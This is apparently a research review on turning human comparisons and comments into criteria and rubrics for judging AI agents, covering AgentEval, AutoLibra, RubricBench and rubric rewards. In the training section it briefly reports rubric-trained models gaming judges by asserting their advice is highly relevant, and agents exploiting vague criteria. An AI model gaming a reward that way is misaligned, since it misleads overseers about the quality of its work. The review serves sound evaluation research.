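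A decision tree, which applies one test after another, would need at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, end points to reproduce a majority vote of 29 yes-or-no principles. Trees small enough to read tend to use only a few of the principles, and they did slightly worse than the majority vote.

The wording of a principle also leaves room for interpretation. When two language models both rated a principle as relevant to a pair, they picked the same winner about 72% of the time. A single model picked the same winner on repeated runs about 80% of the time. Part of the disagreement between models is therefore noise, and part comes from interpreting the words differently. Refining the principles hardly changed the level of agreement.

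### Bringing people back in

If the votes fit many explanations, the obvious remedy is to ask raters for a little more information. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct the conclusions a model draws from their choices. Before anyone votes, a language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs and condenses them into a small set of named qualities, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The method then finds how the 4,096 numbers that describe an option represent each quality. It uses the σ formula above to estimate a person's weights on these qualities alone.

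In experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. Ten named qualities predicted choices left out of the fitting better than ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Most of the numbers made prediction harder, and information from a language model about what people usually care about helped to exclude them.

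After each choice, some participants could also see and edit what the model had inferred from it. Crossing out wrong inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but didn't raise it for films. Resetting each inference on a five-step scale, from "skip" to "love" in the film version, added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Edits helped most when the model had seen few choices.

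Participants in every condition preferred the summaries that used their edits, even in the film condition, where the edits had not improved the predictions. A list therefore still needs to be tested on new votes, even if a rater approves of it. The method also looks less suited to chat answers, where 15 named qualities captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The researchers did not test chat answers on people.

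Written reasons are the other obvious addition to the votes. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example of how badly a guess can go wrong without them. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both answers, the chatbot politely says it does not understand. The preferred answer is longer and repeats the two nonsense words, so a language model might well infer that the rater wanted more detail. In fact, the rater found the other answer dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

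Grounded Constitutional AI has a language model turn raters' written reasons into principles, then groups the principles, summarises each group and tests the summaries against the votes. In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting list to one that the original method had produced from the votes alone. This does not show that the reasons made the difference, because only half of the new list came from them. The other half came from general statements by PRISM participants about how AI should behave. All 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list, and these themes are much more common in the general statements than in the reasons. Fairness, for example, appears in 11.5% of the statements and 0.7% of the reasons.

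Bell and colleagues could isolate the effect of reasons by dropping the general statements and comparing the two lists on held-out votes. A rater's reason may be mistaken, but it can rule out some explanations that the vote leaves open.

### From chat answers to trajectories

Researchers have mostly used chat answers to test whether criteria can be guessed from votes. A pair of answers fits easily into one prompt, and the text contains everything a rater could have reacted to. With trajectories, the language model may have to read dozens of actions and screenshots for each agent. Cost is a manageable part of the problem. Clifford and colleagues estimate that applying the principles takes about 10,000 calls per run, each with roughly 500 input tokens (word fragments). That comes to about $3.40 at the average price they give. If a pair of trajectories took 50,000 tokens, the same run would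 cost about $340.

What the model sees matters more. If researchers shortened each trajectory to a written log of actions, the model could not propose smoothness, the navigation raters' most common reason, because the log would contain nothing about jerky camera movement.

Success would also dominate the votes, as it did in *RoboArena*. On similar pairs, a list containing only the principle "prefer the agent that got further" would score far higher than any list in the table above, but we would learn nothing from it about how people want the task done. For trajectories, researchers should report accuracy separately for pairs in which both agents succeeded.

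A program can measure many qualities of a trajectory, such as time taken, collisions and doors left open, so it could replace the judge model in the testing step for those criteria. That would remove the disagreement between models about what those criteria mean. A language model could propose the criteria, a program could measure them, and the σ formula could supply the weights. Researchers can also have agents in a simulator repeat a task with one behaviour changed, producing the pairs needed to separate speed from naturalness.

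The Minecraft dataset *BEDD* would be a good place to try this because it has both votes and written justifications. Researchers could recover criteria from the votes and videos alone, then check how many appear in the justifications. Criteria that predict votes but never appear there may be influences that raters don't notice or don't like to mention.

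## Can a language model propose the criteria instead of people?

Arabzadeh and colleagues built AgentEval on the idea that comparison brings out criteria, but the system needs no raters or votes. A language model reads a task description with examples of success and failure, writes a list of criteria, and then scores agents on that list. This is much faster and cheaper than collecting comparisons from people. However, the list is the model's prediction of what people care about, and the method doesn't require anyone to confirm it.

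### Critic, quantifier and verifier

AgentEval has three components, each a language model with its own instructions. The critic proposes criteria. It receives the task description and, optionally, pairs of attempts at the task, typically a success and a failure. It returns criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each with a description and a set of permitted values. AG2's *How to Assess Utility of LLM-powered Applications?* (2023), a post announcing the first version, prints the instructions, which ask for criteria that are "distinguishable, quantifiable, and not redundant". (AG2 maintains a version of AutoGen, the open-source library of agent software that included AgentEval.)

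The quantifier reads one attempt, s, and picks a permitted value for each criterion. If Qᵢ(s | cᵢ) is the value it picks for criterion cᵢ, the result is

U(s) = {Qᵢ(s | cᵢ)}, for i = 1, …, n.

U(s), which Arabzadeh and colleagues call the utility of the attempt, is a list of scores rather than a single number. Suppose the criteria are planning and efficiency, each scored from 0 to 3. Kitchen agent A, which carries the apple to the bin but finishes in nine actions, might get {1, 3}, and the slower but tidier agent B might get {3, 2}. Deciding which is better would require weights like those in the previous section, and AgentEval has no votes to fit them to.

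The verifier, which Arabzadeh and colleagues added in the second version, decides which criteria to keep:

1. Run the critic 50 times with different random seeds, and have a language model condense the 50 lists into one.
2. Run the quantifier 18 times on every attempt, and measure how much the scores on each criterion vary.
3. Damage the attempts on purpose, and score them again.
4. Keep the criteria whose scores vary little between runs and fall when the attempt is damaged.

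The developer sets the thresholds. A criterion can pass every step without anyone having asked a user about it.

### Three ways of solving mathematics problems

The main test used 120 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, all from the hardest of five levels, with 20 from each of six topics. Three programs had solved them: AutoGen, ReAct and plain GPT-4. All three relied on GPT-4, as did AgentEval, so the same model produced the solutions and evaluated them.

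The printed list has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 2: clarity, efficiency, error analysis and completeness. The results also cover accuracy, which is not on the list. The description of completeness is "Quality of code in terms of efficiency and elegance", but AG2's post has the same wording for a different criterion, code efficiency. This may be only an error in the table, but if the quantifier received the same text, its completeness scores measured something other than completeness.

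AutoGen's solutions scored highest for accuracy, completeness and efficiency. On most criteria, correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones, which Arabzadeh and colleagues take as confirmation that the scores are meaningful. This is rather weak confirmation, because a halo effect would produce the same pattern. A finding in the earlier version is more useful to a developer, because a success rate would not show it. AutoGen's failed solutions were more complete and more efficient than plain GPT-4's failed solutions.

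Error analysis, the criterion for identifying and describing possible errors, did not separate successes from failures. In 50 runs of the quantifier, sometimes the correct solutions scored higher and sometimes the incorrect ones did. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that the criterion is unclear or unsuited to the task, or that the quantifier cannot score it, and they advise changing or dropping it. The instability is a good reason to do so, but the failure to track success is not, because judging criteria that way would make success itself the best criterion. A correct solution may have no errors to discuss, and a student might still value a warning about common mistakes.

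### Does running the critic again help?

The critic's list of criteria changes from run to run, so AG2's post recommends running it at least twice and picking the criteria that matter for the application. Arabzadeh and colleagues ran the critic 50 times with different seeds to see how many criteria there were to find. They gave it either the task description alone or the description with examples from one of the solvers.

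Many of the "new" criteria repeated old ones in different words, such as "time taken" and "time to completion". To merge them, Arabzadeh and colleagues used a small language model to turn each criterion into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity of every two lists, which is 1 when they match. They counted two criteria as one if their similarity exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.85 and 1, the last of which merges nothing. The number of distinct criteria depended on the threshold, but it levelled off with more runs.

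Example solutions sometimes add criteria that the task description alone would not suggest. For instance, a critic that sees solutions containing computer code may propose code efficiency. According to the summary in the earlier version of the paper, examples made the criteria more varied. But in the later version, only AutoGen's solutions did so, and the description alone produced more distinct criteria than examples from ReAct or plain GPT-4 did.

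A count that levels off shows that the model has stopped producing new criteria, which helps control costs, but it doesn't show that the list covers what people care about. Condensing the lists also left some oddities. The combined mathematics list includes the difficulty of the problem, which is not a quality of the solution, and a reliability scale on which 0 means trusted and 2 means distrusted.

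### How stable are the scores?

Arabzadeh and colleagues measure stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated scores divided by their mean. They report that it is "around or below 0.5" for almost all criteria and conclude that the quantifier is "quite robust". The table uses invented scores to show what various coefficients could mean for one solution scored 50 times on a scale from 0 to 2.

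| Runs scoring 0, 1 and 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 38, 6 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 8, 9, 33 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 0, 25, 25 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 25, 25, 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Equal thirds (random scoring) | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 33% |

In the second row, the quantifier rates the same solution complete in 33 runs, mostly complete in 9 and incomplete in 8. Two runs picked at random would agree only about half the time. Few people would consider a human rater this inconsistent to be robust. The experiments ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

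The third and fourth rows contain the same amount of disagreement, but the coefficient is three times as large in the fourth because the mean is lower. The measure therefore favours criteria on which most solutions do well, and reversing a scale changes the result.

An average over many solutions varies much less than a single score. If each solution's score has a standard deviation of 0.75 and the errors are independent, the average over 120 solutions has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. "Quite robust" is therefore a fair description when a developer compares the average scores of two agents, but it is too generous for the score on a single attempt, which the developer would look at to find out what went wrong.

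Arabzadeh and colleagues also plot how much the coefficients change with each additional run, and find that the changes become trivial after about 18. This justifies stopping at 18 but does not show how consistent the quantifier is. The estimate would also stabilise if the quantifier scored at random, because each new run has less effect as runs accumulate. A quantifier that gave every solution a 1 would have a coefficient of zero, so consistency alone cannot show that a criterion is informative.

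### Deleting a quarter of the sentences

The deletion check is meant to catch uninformative criteria. Arabzadeh and colleagues randomly removed 25% of the sentences from each mathematics solution and had the quantifier score what was left. Scores for clarity and completeness fell, as they should, and so did scores for most criteria on the longer combined list. The verifier drops a criterion if damaged solutions score at least as high on it as the originals.

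This rule works against criteria that reward brevity. AG2's *AgentEval* (2024), a post about the second version, gives conciseness as a sample criterion and defines it as avoiding unnecessary steps. Removing a quarter of a long-winded solution may well make it more concise, and if the quantifier scored it higher for that, the verifier would discard the criterion. Similarly, deleting some of agent B's fourteen actions from a log would make B look faster, so the check is likely to discard speed too. The check suits qualities that get worse when something is missing.

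Even a criterion that passes may not reward improvement. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, using answers to 105 health questions, each with a list of criteria written by experts. Three newer language models wrote their own lists. The researchers then had a model edit the answers to fail or pass every criterion on one list, either the experts' or a model's, and checked how the scores on the other changed.

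Editing answers to fail the model-written criteria also substantially lowered their scores on the experts' criteria. Editing answers to meet the model-written criteria had much less effect. Answers edited to meet the list from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, scored no better on the experts' criteria, and those edited to meet the list from Opus-5, the strongest of the three models, scored slightly better. The experiment used health answers, not agents, but it suggests that showing that failing the criteria makes answers worse is easier than showing that meeting them makes answers better. A developer who wants to improve an agent needs criteria that also improve its behaviour when met.

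### A hot apple in a text log

In their second test, Arabzadeh and colleagues compared three agents on 134 games in ALFWorld, the simulated household. ReAct plans and acts by itself. One version of AutoGen separates the planner from the part that carries out the actions, and another adds a third part that supplies common-sense knowledge when the agent starts repeating its mistakes.

The critic produced seven criteria: task understanding, plan making, action decision, action execution, response to feedback, correctness of action and use of "TERMINATE", the word an agent uses to end its attempt. ReAct scored clearly lowest on all seven. The two versions of AutoGen scored similarly, but the one with the common-sense part did slightly better on response to feedback and action execution. Such a part could plausibly help with both, so the scores may help a developer understand why an agent does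 well.

Most criteria separated successful games from failed ones. Task understanding barely did, and Arabzadeh and colleagues give three possible explanations:

- All the agents understood the task, including those that failed.
- The criterion is redundant for these agents.
- The quantifier cannot score it meaningfully.

They do not try to decide among these explanations. One way would be to add games in which an agent plainly misunderstands the task, for instance by heating a mug when told to heat an apple. If that agent's score for task understanding stayed high, the quantifier would be at fault. If the score fell, the criterion would work, and the original agents probably did understand the task.

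The criteria that did separate successes from failures may have done so because the logs stated the outcome. In the example log that Arabzadeh and colleagues print, the simulator's output includes "Task success" and an instruction for the agent to reply with the closing word. If the quantifier's input included this line, it could identify the attempt as successful without evaluating the plan or the actions. Arabzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that use of the closing word is itself almost a record of success.

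The judge prompt in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) addresses this kind of leak by telling the model to judge the behaviour itself and not to guess whether the run succeeded. The model must also quote the offending step word for word, and it can answer "not applicable" if the relevant situation never arose. The instruction not to guess probably helps, but deleting the announcement from the log would be safer.

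The seven criteria include neither speed nor naturalness, the two stock examples. Speed does appear on the longer list that Arabzadeh and colleagues obtained from 50 runs of the critic. That list includes task time, with values from slow to very fast, and efficiency, which compares the number of steps with the smallest number possible.

Naturalness is harder. The closest entry on the longer list is interaction flow, the "smoothness and continuity" of the agent's interactions with its surroundings. But a movement in ALFWorld is a line of text such as "go to microwave 1", with no path, posture or pace, so a reader of the log could notice only unnatural choices, such as taking the apple to the rubbish bin.

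The longer list also shows that the critic draws on the agent's instructions. These tell the household agent to choose only from the available actions, pick up the target object as soon as it finds it, keep to a set format and end the attempt only in certain circumstances. At least eight criteria restate these rules, including "legal actions", "target acquisition" and "format adherence". They are reasonable checks for a programmer, but a person watching the kitchen would not know the rules existed and might care more about whether the agent shut the fridge, which neither list includes.

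### A failure in place of a preference

The overlap with the instructions might matter less if the examples showed the critic what people like. But when one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the failure tends to dominate the comparison, as it did in raters' explanations. A model that generalises from such a pair will probably list what an agent needs to finish the task, and the seven household criteria roughly fit that description.

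Arabzadeh and colleagues intend AgentEval for tasks with many successful solutions, where a developer wants to know which success people would prefer. Giving the critic one success and one failure is therefore a strange choice. Two successes and a person's vote between them would be more informative, and the critic could accept them, since its input can be any pair in which one attempt is preferred. Neither version of the paper reports trying this.

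The quantifier differs even more from the human procedure because it scores one attempt at a time, like the students who saw only one music dictionary.

Arabzadeh and colleagues use a language model instead of people for practical reasons. Developers build agents for far more tasks than anyone can write benchmarks for, and they want results while they are still changing the software. Human evaluation is slow and expensive. For 120 attempts, the verifier's stability check alone takes 2,160 runs of the quantifier, which would take a person 180 hours at five minutes each.

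They also point out that a person can take over any of the three roles. An expert could write the criteria in place of the critic, or help the verifier remove the unimportant ones. AG2's 2024 post strongly recommends that developers check the proposed criteria themselves. This is sensible, since it is easier to cross out a bad criterion than to think of a good one. But developers are unlikely to notice criteria missing from the list, and they may not care about the same things as users.

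In the second version of the paper, Arabzadeh and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation and say that such evaluation would have cost too much. The only human check was on the household criteria. Researchers who worked closely on such tasks confirmed that these criteria were relevant, but the paper does not say how many researchers were consulted or what they were asked. Even if every criterion is relevant, the list can still omit the qualities that decide people's votes.

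### How close do models come to human criteria?

Newer studies, mostly of written answers, have measured the gap that AgentEval left open. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human preference and a list of criteria that people had written from the instruction alone. Five automatic systems for writing criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing on the human lists. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be sensible, since people can overlook things.

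The missing criteria affected how well the models judged answers. Zhang and colleagues asked seven judge models to choose the better of two answers with no criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, and with human criteria. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with the human preference on 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5% of pairs respectively. Across the seven models, agreement was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with the models' own. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues selected many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

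One instruction reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks. Criteria like these could also favour an agent that guesses which apple its owner meant over one that asks.

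Running the critic 50 times would probably not have closed such a gap. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of samples of model-written criteria from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and another model's hardly changed. Human examples seem to help more. The system that recovered the most human criteria started from broad categories that people had chosen. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models on their own captured the general intent of human criteria but missed the detail, and that showing them human-written criteria for similar questions brought their criteria closer to the human ones.

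*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, warns that model-written criteria may be worse than none. They can be in individual cases, as with the missing interest rate, but all seven of Zhang and colleagues' judge models did better on average with their own criteria than without any, by 1.6 to 19 points. The survey also reports that criteria from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. AgentEval used GPT-4 as both critic and quantifier, so its stability results don't show whether another model would have produced or applied the same list.

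For agents, the closest evidence is about how models design evaluations. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to evaluate 20 agents from their code and logs. Without guidance, the assistants produced more than 12 measures per agent and favoured things that are easy to count, such as delays and the amount of text processed. One of them scored travel plans by searching for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" got the same score as a detailed plan for a visit.

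Zhou and colleagues then gave an assistant written instructions, templates and code for evaluation. Three experts compared its evaluations with those of an assistant that planned without this help, and preferred its evaluations in 79.5% of comparisons. Expert knowledge therefore improved the choice of measures, at least in the judgment of other experts. The study did not test whether the measures matched what users of the 20 agents preferred.

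Researchers could fairly easily test whether AgentEval's method can replace human comparisons. They could give one critic a success and a failure, another two successes, and a third two successes with people's votes and reasons. They would then check how well each critic's list of criteria predicts new human votes between successful agents. If the first list did as well as the third, the human comparisons would be unnecessary for this purpose.

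### What became of AgentEval

No independent group appears to have repeated the AgentEval experiments. According to its *Release History*, AG2 deprecated the AgentEval module, which it described as an experimental evaluation framework, in version 0.12 and removed it in version 0.14. The library apparently never contained a verifier, since the 2024 post listed it as still under development and the removed components include the critic and the quantifier but no verifier. The scores came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model might well give steadier ones, but it would not fix the other weaknesses, which are the choice of examples and the absence of people.

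The idea of drawing criteria from successes and failures is still used in training. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained each model on several environments at once, including ALFWorld. A language model first read attempts by a partly trained model and named the behaviours it saw, such as repeating a failed action. Most of these attempts failed, so the researchers added successful ones by a stronger model to get enough examples of good behaviour. This produced a vocabulary of 82 behaviours, 59 of which applied to the environments in the main experiments.

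A judge model then tagged each new attempt with behaviours from this vocabulary. Wang and colleagues used the tags to choose which attempts to train on, to show the model desirable behaviour and to steer it away from recurring mistakes. This method had the highest average success rate of those compared. Successful and failed attempts are suitable examples here because the aim is to make agents succeed more often, not to find out which successful attempts people prefer.

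Wang and colleagues used the list of behaviours to help select training examples, not as a reward. They argue that a reward requires a nearly complete and well-calibrated list, since it would give no credit for good behaviour that the list omits, and a badly judged item may reward the wrong behaviour. Omitting a behaviour is a milder error when selecting examples, because it makes two attempts look more alike than they are.

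## How are the criteria used again, and do they hold up?

People can use a list of criteria to score new agents, instruct a judge model, choose between agents with different strengths, or adjust and train an agent. A vague criterion makes scores less reliable. Flaws in the list matter most in training, because an agent rewarded for meeting a vague criterion may learn to exploit the vagueness.

### Turning comments into scores

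Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, describe a method that turns people's comments on agents into criteria that a judge model can apply. Each comment is about a single trajectory, so it doesn't explain a vote. In CoGym, where a person and an agent work together on tasks such as planning a holiday, the comments came from the agents' users. In the other environments, five of the researchers read trajectories as text and wrote one comment on each, which took them less than five minutes. The method has four steps:

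1. Ground. A language model splits a comment into separate points and finds the behaviour that each point refers to. One user wrote that the agent had produced a consistent itinerary but froze in the last few minutes. This gives two entries, one positive and one negative, each linked to a part of the trajectory.
2. Cluster. A language model groups entries about similar behaviour, whatever their sign. Praise for writing and running a script quickly joins the complaint about freezing, because both concern how promptly the agent responds.
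3. Define. The model writes a definition for each group and lists examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. Score. A judge model gives each new trajectory +1, −1 or "not applicable" on every criterion. An agent's score on a criterion is the share of +1s among the trajectories to which it applies.

Zhu and colleagues test a list of criteria by comparing the judge model's ratings with the comments. Coverage is the share of points in the comments that match a rating of the same sign. Redundancy is the share of ratings that match no point in the comments. Suppose a comment on kitchen agent A praises its speed and criticises its pointless trip to the bin, and the judge model rates A +1 for speed, +1 for careful handling and −1 for shutting doors. Coverage is one half, because no criterion covers the trip, and redundancy is two thirds.

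A program generates 20 lists of 4 to 13 criteria, keeps those within one percentage point of the best coverage and picks the least redundant. It then repeats the search among lists of similar length. Coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 criteria. It reached 88% in two sets of web tasks but only 60% in Sotopia, a set of simulated social encounters. Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on comments that the method had not used.

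Minimising redundancy tends to drop criteria that people seldom volunteer, which probably include most safety criteria. In the kitchen example, the rating for shutting doors counts as redundant, although the commenter may not have noticed the open door. A developer would have to add the dropped criteria by hand.

Human reviewers judged 95% of the grounded entries, 92% of the judge model's ratings and 90% of the matches fully correct. They did not review the clustering, because it would have meant sorting more than 400 entries. This is a significant gap, because the clustering determines which criteria end up on the list.

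The lists include responsiveness in CoGym, step efficiency on the web and conversational naturalness in Sotopia, so people bring up speed and naturalness even without seeing two agents side by side. This is consistent with Hsee's account of evaluability, because most people know roughly how long a reply should take, even if they don't know how many actions it takes to heat an apple.

Zhu and colleagues then used the criteria to improve agents. In Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by moving words around, two of the researchers rewrote the agent's prompt to raise its scores on the criteria and ignored its success rate. In each round, they worked from 18 trajectories on 6 of the 40 puzzles. After three rounds, the success rate across all 40 puzzles rose from 33.3% to 52.7%, according to the paper's table (the text gives 25% and 55%). Some of this gain may have come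 from the researchers reading the trajectories, which would have taught them something even without the criteria.

For web tasks, the researchers fine-tuned an agent on the 10% of trajectories with the highest total scores, and its success rate rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Fine-tuning on trajectories that a judge model classified as reaching the goal brought no significant improvement. This is better evidence for the criteria because no one rewrote a prompt by hand.

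### Criteria change as people apply them

A judge model needs its criteria in words, and people rarely find the right words on the first try. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 practitioners at one company to write criteria for three kinds of text: article summaries, answers to employees' questions and invitations to an office party. Participants worked on each kind twice, once for direct scoring, where they wrote a question and a scale of possible answers, and once for pairwise comparison, where they wrote only the quality to compare. In pairwise comparison, the judge model ranked the texts by how many pairings each won. After each run, participants saw where the judge model disagreed with them and could revise the criterion until they were satisfied.

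The participants ran 131 evaluations, significantly more of them under direct scoring. The reported difference of 0.72 runs implies about 1.8 runs per task for direct scoring and 1.1 for pairwise comparison, so people mostly kept their first pairwise criterion. In direct scoring, 37% of revisions made a definition more specific, and 18% switched to another judge model. People also added and removed points on the scale, which a pairwise criterion doesn't have. Fewer revisions don't show that the pairwise criteria were better, because the judge model's explanations were harder to access in that condition and the study did not test the finished criteria on a larger set of texts.

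Seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the rest said it depended on the task. One participant objected that a ranking always has a winner, even if every text is bad. Another found pairwise comparison easier for summaries because it is hard to say in the abstract what makes a summary good.

The wording of the criteria varied widely. To make an invitation "inclusive", some participants wanted it to name every holiday, while others wanted it to name none. One took the word to be about money and checked that the gifts stayed within a $40 budget. Other criteria were too narrow to reuse. One criterion for summaries required a description of a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date, which would not help evaluate summaries of other articles. Similarly, "Does not carry the apple to the bin" would not help evaluate an agent that does the laundry.

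In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for the way people change their criteria while grading. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a program that suggests criteria and looks for automatic checks that agree with the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. The practitioners graded lists of well-known people and things that a language model had extracted from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those made up mostly of proper nouns.

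Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because people adapt their criteria to whatever the model produces. Their study can't settle this, since it had only nine participants working on one task for up to 40 minutes. If they are right, a rater who has watched ten kitchen agents leave the fridge open may stop minding. In that case, a rubric based on the rater's later comments would be more lenient than one based on the earlier ones.

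Pairwise comparison should prevent part of this drift. A rater who only has to say which list has more proper nouns doesn't need a threshold that could shift. But the rater can still change their mind about how much proper nouns matter. Researchers could detect this by repeating the first few pairs at the end of a session and checking whether the votes and reasons have changed.

Ashktorab and colleagues found that the judge model can also influence the drift. Some participants changed their expected result after reading the model's explanation, and one said the model had been more accurate than they were. These participants may well have learned something, but the choice blindness experiments give reason to worry that a fluent explanation is persuasive even when it is wrong. Saving people's answers before they see the model's would at least keep a record of both.

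### When no agent wins on every criterion

Different criteria can favour different agents, even once they are settled. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to choose between agents without first combining the criteria into a weighted sum. The table shows invented votes, out of 100, for the two kitchen agents and a third agent, C, which is fairly quick and fairly tidy.

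| Comparison | Which was faster? | Which was tidier? |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80–20 | 20–80 |
| C against A | 40–60 | 55–45 |
| C against B | 55–45 | 40–60 |

A beats both of the others on speed, and B beats both on tidiness. Suppose speed has weight w and tidiness has weight 1 − w. C's weighted share of the votes against A is 40w + 55(1 − w), which reaches 50 only if w is at most one third. Against B it is 55w + 40(1 − w), which reaches 50 only if w is at least two thirds. No weight satisfies both conditions, so C can't win under any weighting. Yet C is the only agent that gets at least 40 votes on both criteria against every rival, and a household that dislikes both slowness and mess might well choose it.

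Bhatia and colleagues have the designer specify a target set, meaning the combinations of scores that are good enough, such as at least 40% on each criterion. For each agent, they find the opponent against which its scores fall furthest short of the target set. The agent with the smallest such shortfall wins, and they call it the Blackwell winner. In the example, A falls 20 votes short on tidiness against B, B falls 20 short on speed against A, and C meets the target, so C wins. They prove that a suitable target set can reproduce the result of any weighting, but that some target sets give results no weighting can reproduce.

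The winner may also be a random mixture of agents, and the user study tested such mixtures. In the study, 50 online workers first compared five self-driving policies in a simulator, overall and on five criteria: less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. One policy won the overall comparison and came first under all nine weightings of the criteria the researchers tried, including the workers' own stated weights. The researchers had chosen two target sets in advance, and each produced a mixture that switched at random between policies during a drive.

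When 41 other people compared the mixtures with the original policies, 66% preferred one mixture to the overall winner, but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other. Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.03 for the successful mixture. Since either mixture could have supported their hypothesis, a fairer figure is about 0.06. The method can apparently find an option that weighting misses, but the result depends heavily on the target set, which the designer must supply.

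Votes can help show whether a weighted sum is suitable at all. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with every permissible set of weights and uses a rater's votes to rule some out. In the kitchen example, a rater who prefers C to A rules out any weight on speed above one third, and if they also prefer C to B, they rule out any weight below two thirds. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum can't represent that rater. If some weights remain, researchers still have to check them against new votes.

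### Asking for a little more or a little less

A user who already has an agent may only want to adjust it. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), the user watches a simulated robot walk and can ask for softer or smaller steps. The system changes the robot's behaviour and shows the result, and this repeats until the user is satisfied.

The system first has to learn what "softly" looks like. The developers rank about 200 clips by each quality, and a neural network learns to score the clips so that the scores match the ranking. The network uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the strengths measure how much of the quality a clip contains, not how much people like it. A second network learns a reward that is highest when the behaviour has a given amount of each quality. When the user asks for softer steps, the system raises the target for softness and searches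 for the right value by repeatedly halving the range.

Guan and colleagues tried to reach 20 target behaviours in each of four simulations. The table compares their method with one that learns from ordinary votes between two clips. The averages include only successful attempts.

| Simulation | Success with requests | Requests needed | Success with votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |
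| Car changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Arm lifting an object | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Crawling snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | – |

The requests are in addition to the 200 ranked clips, which developers rank only once. If ranking a clip takes as long as voting on a pair, the method saves effort in the driving simulation from the second user onwards.

This method lets a user stop asking for more speed once the agent is fast enough, unlike a rubric that rewards speed. But Guan and colleagues judged success by automatic measurements of each quality, not by whether users were happy. The method also worked less well near the extremes, such as very soft steps. And the user has to know which quality to change, so the method doesn't help someone who feels a robot walks oddly but can't say why.

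### Training on a rubric

Developers can also use the whole rubric as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, a judge model marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0), and the reward for an answer is

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that the usual reward in mathematics, which depends only on a correct final answer, is the special case of a single criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which combining the two, with exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, beat either alone. For the kitchen agents, a program could check that the hot apple is in the fridge, and the rubric could cover the rest.

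Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured a gain from criteria drawn from comparisons, though a language model did the comparing. They trained a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions with human-written rubrics. At each training step, another language model compared eight pairs of answers to a question, with one answer in each pair from the model in training and the other from an earlier version of it. The comparing model looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover and wrote new criteria for them. They did this during training because new faults appear along the way. For example, models trained on rubrics have learned to state that their advice is highly relevant, and the judge model often accepts the claim.

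The table shows each version's win rate on AlpacaEval with automatic judging, before and after adjusting for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, against the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
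| Plus criteria from pairs, against the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

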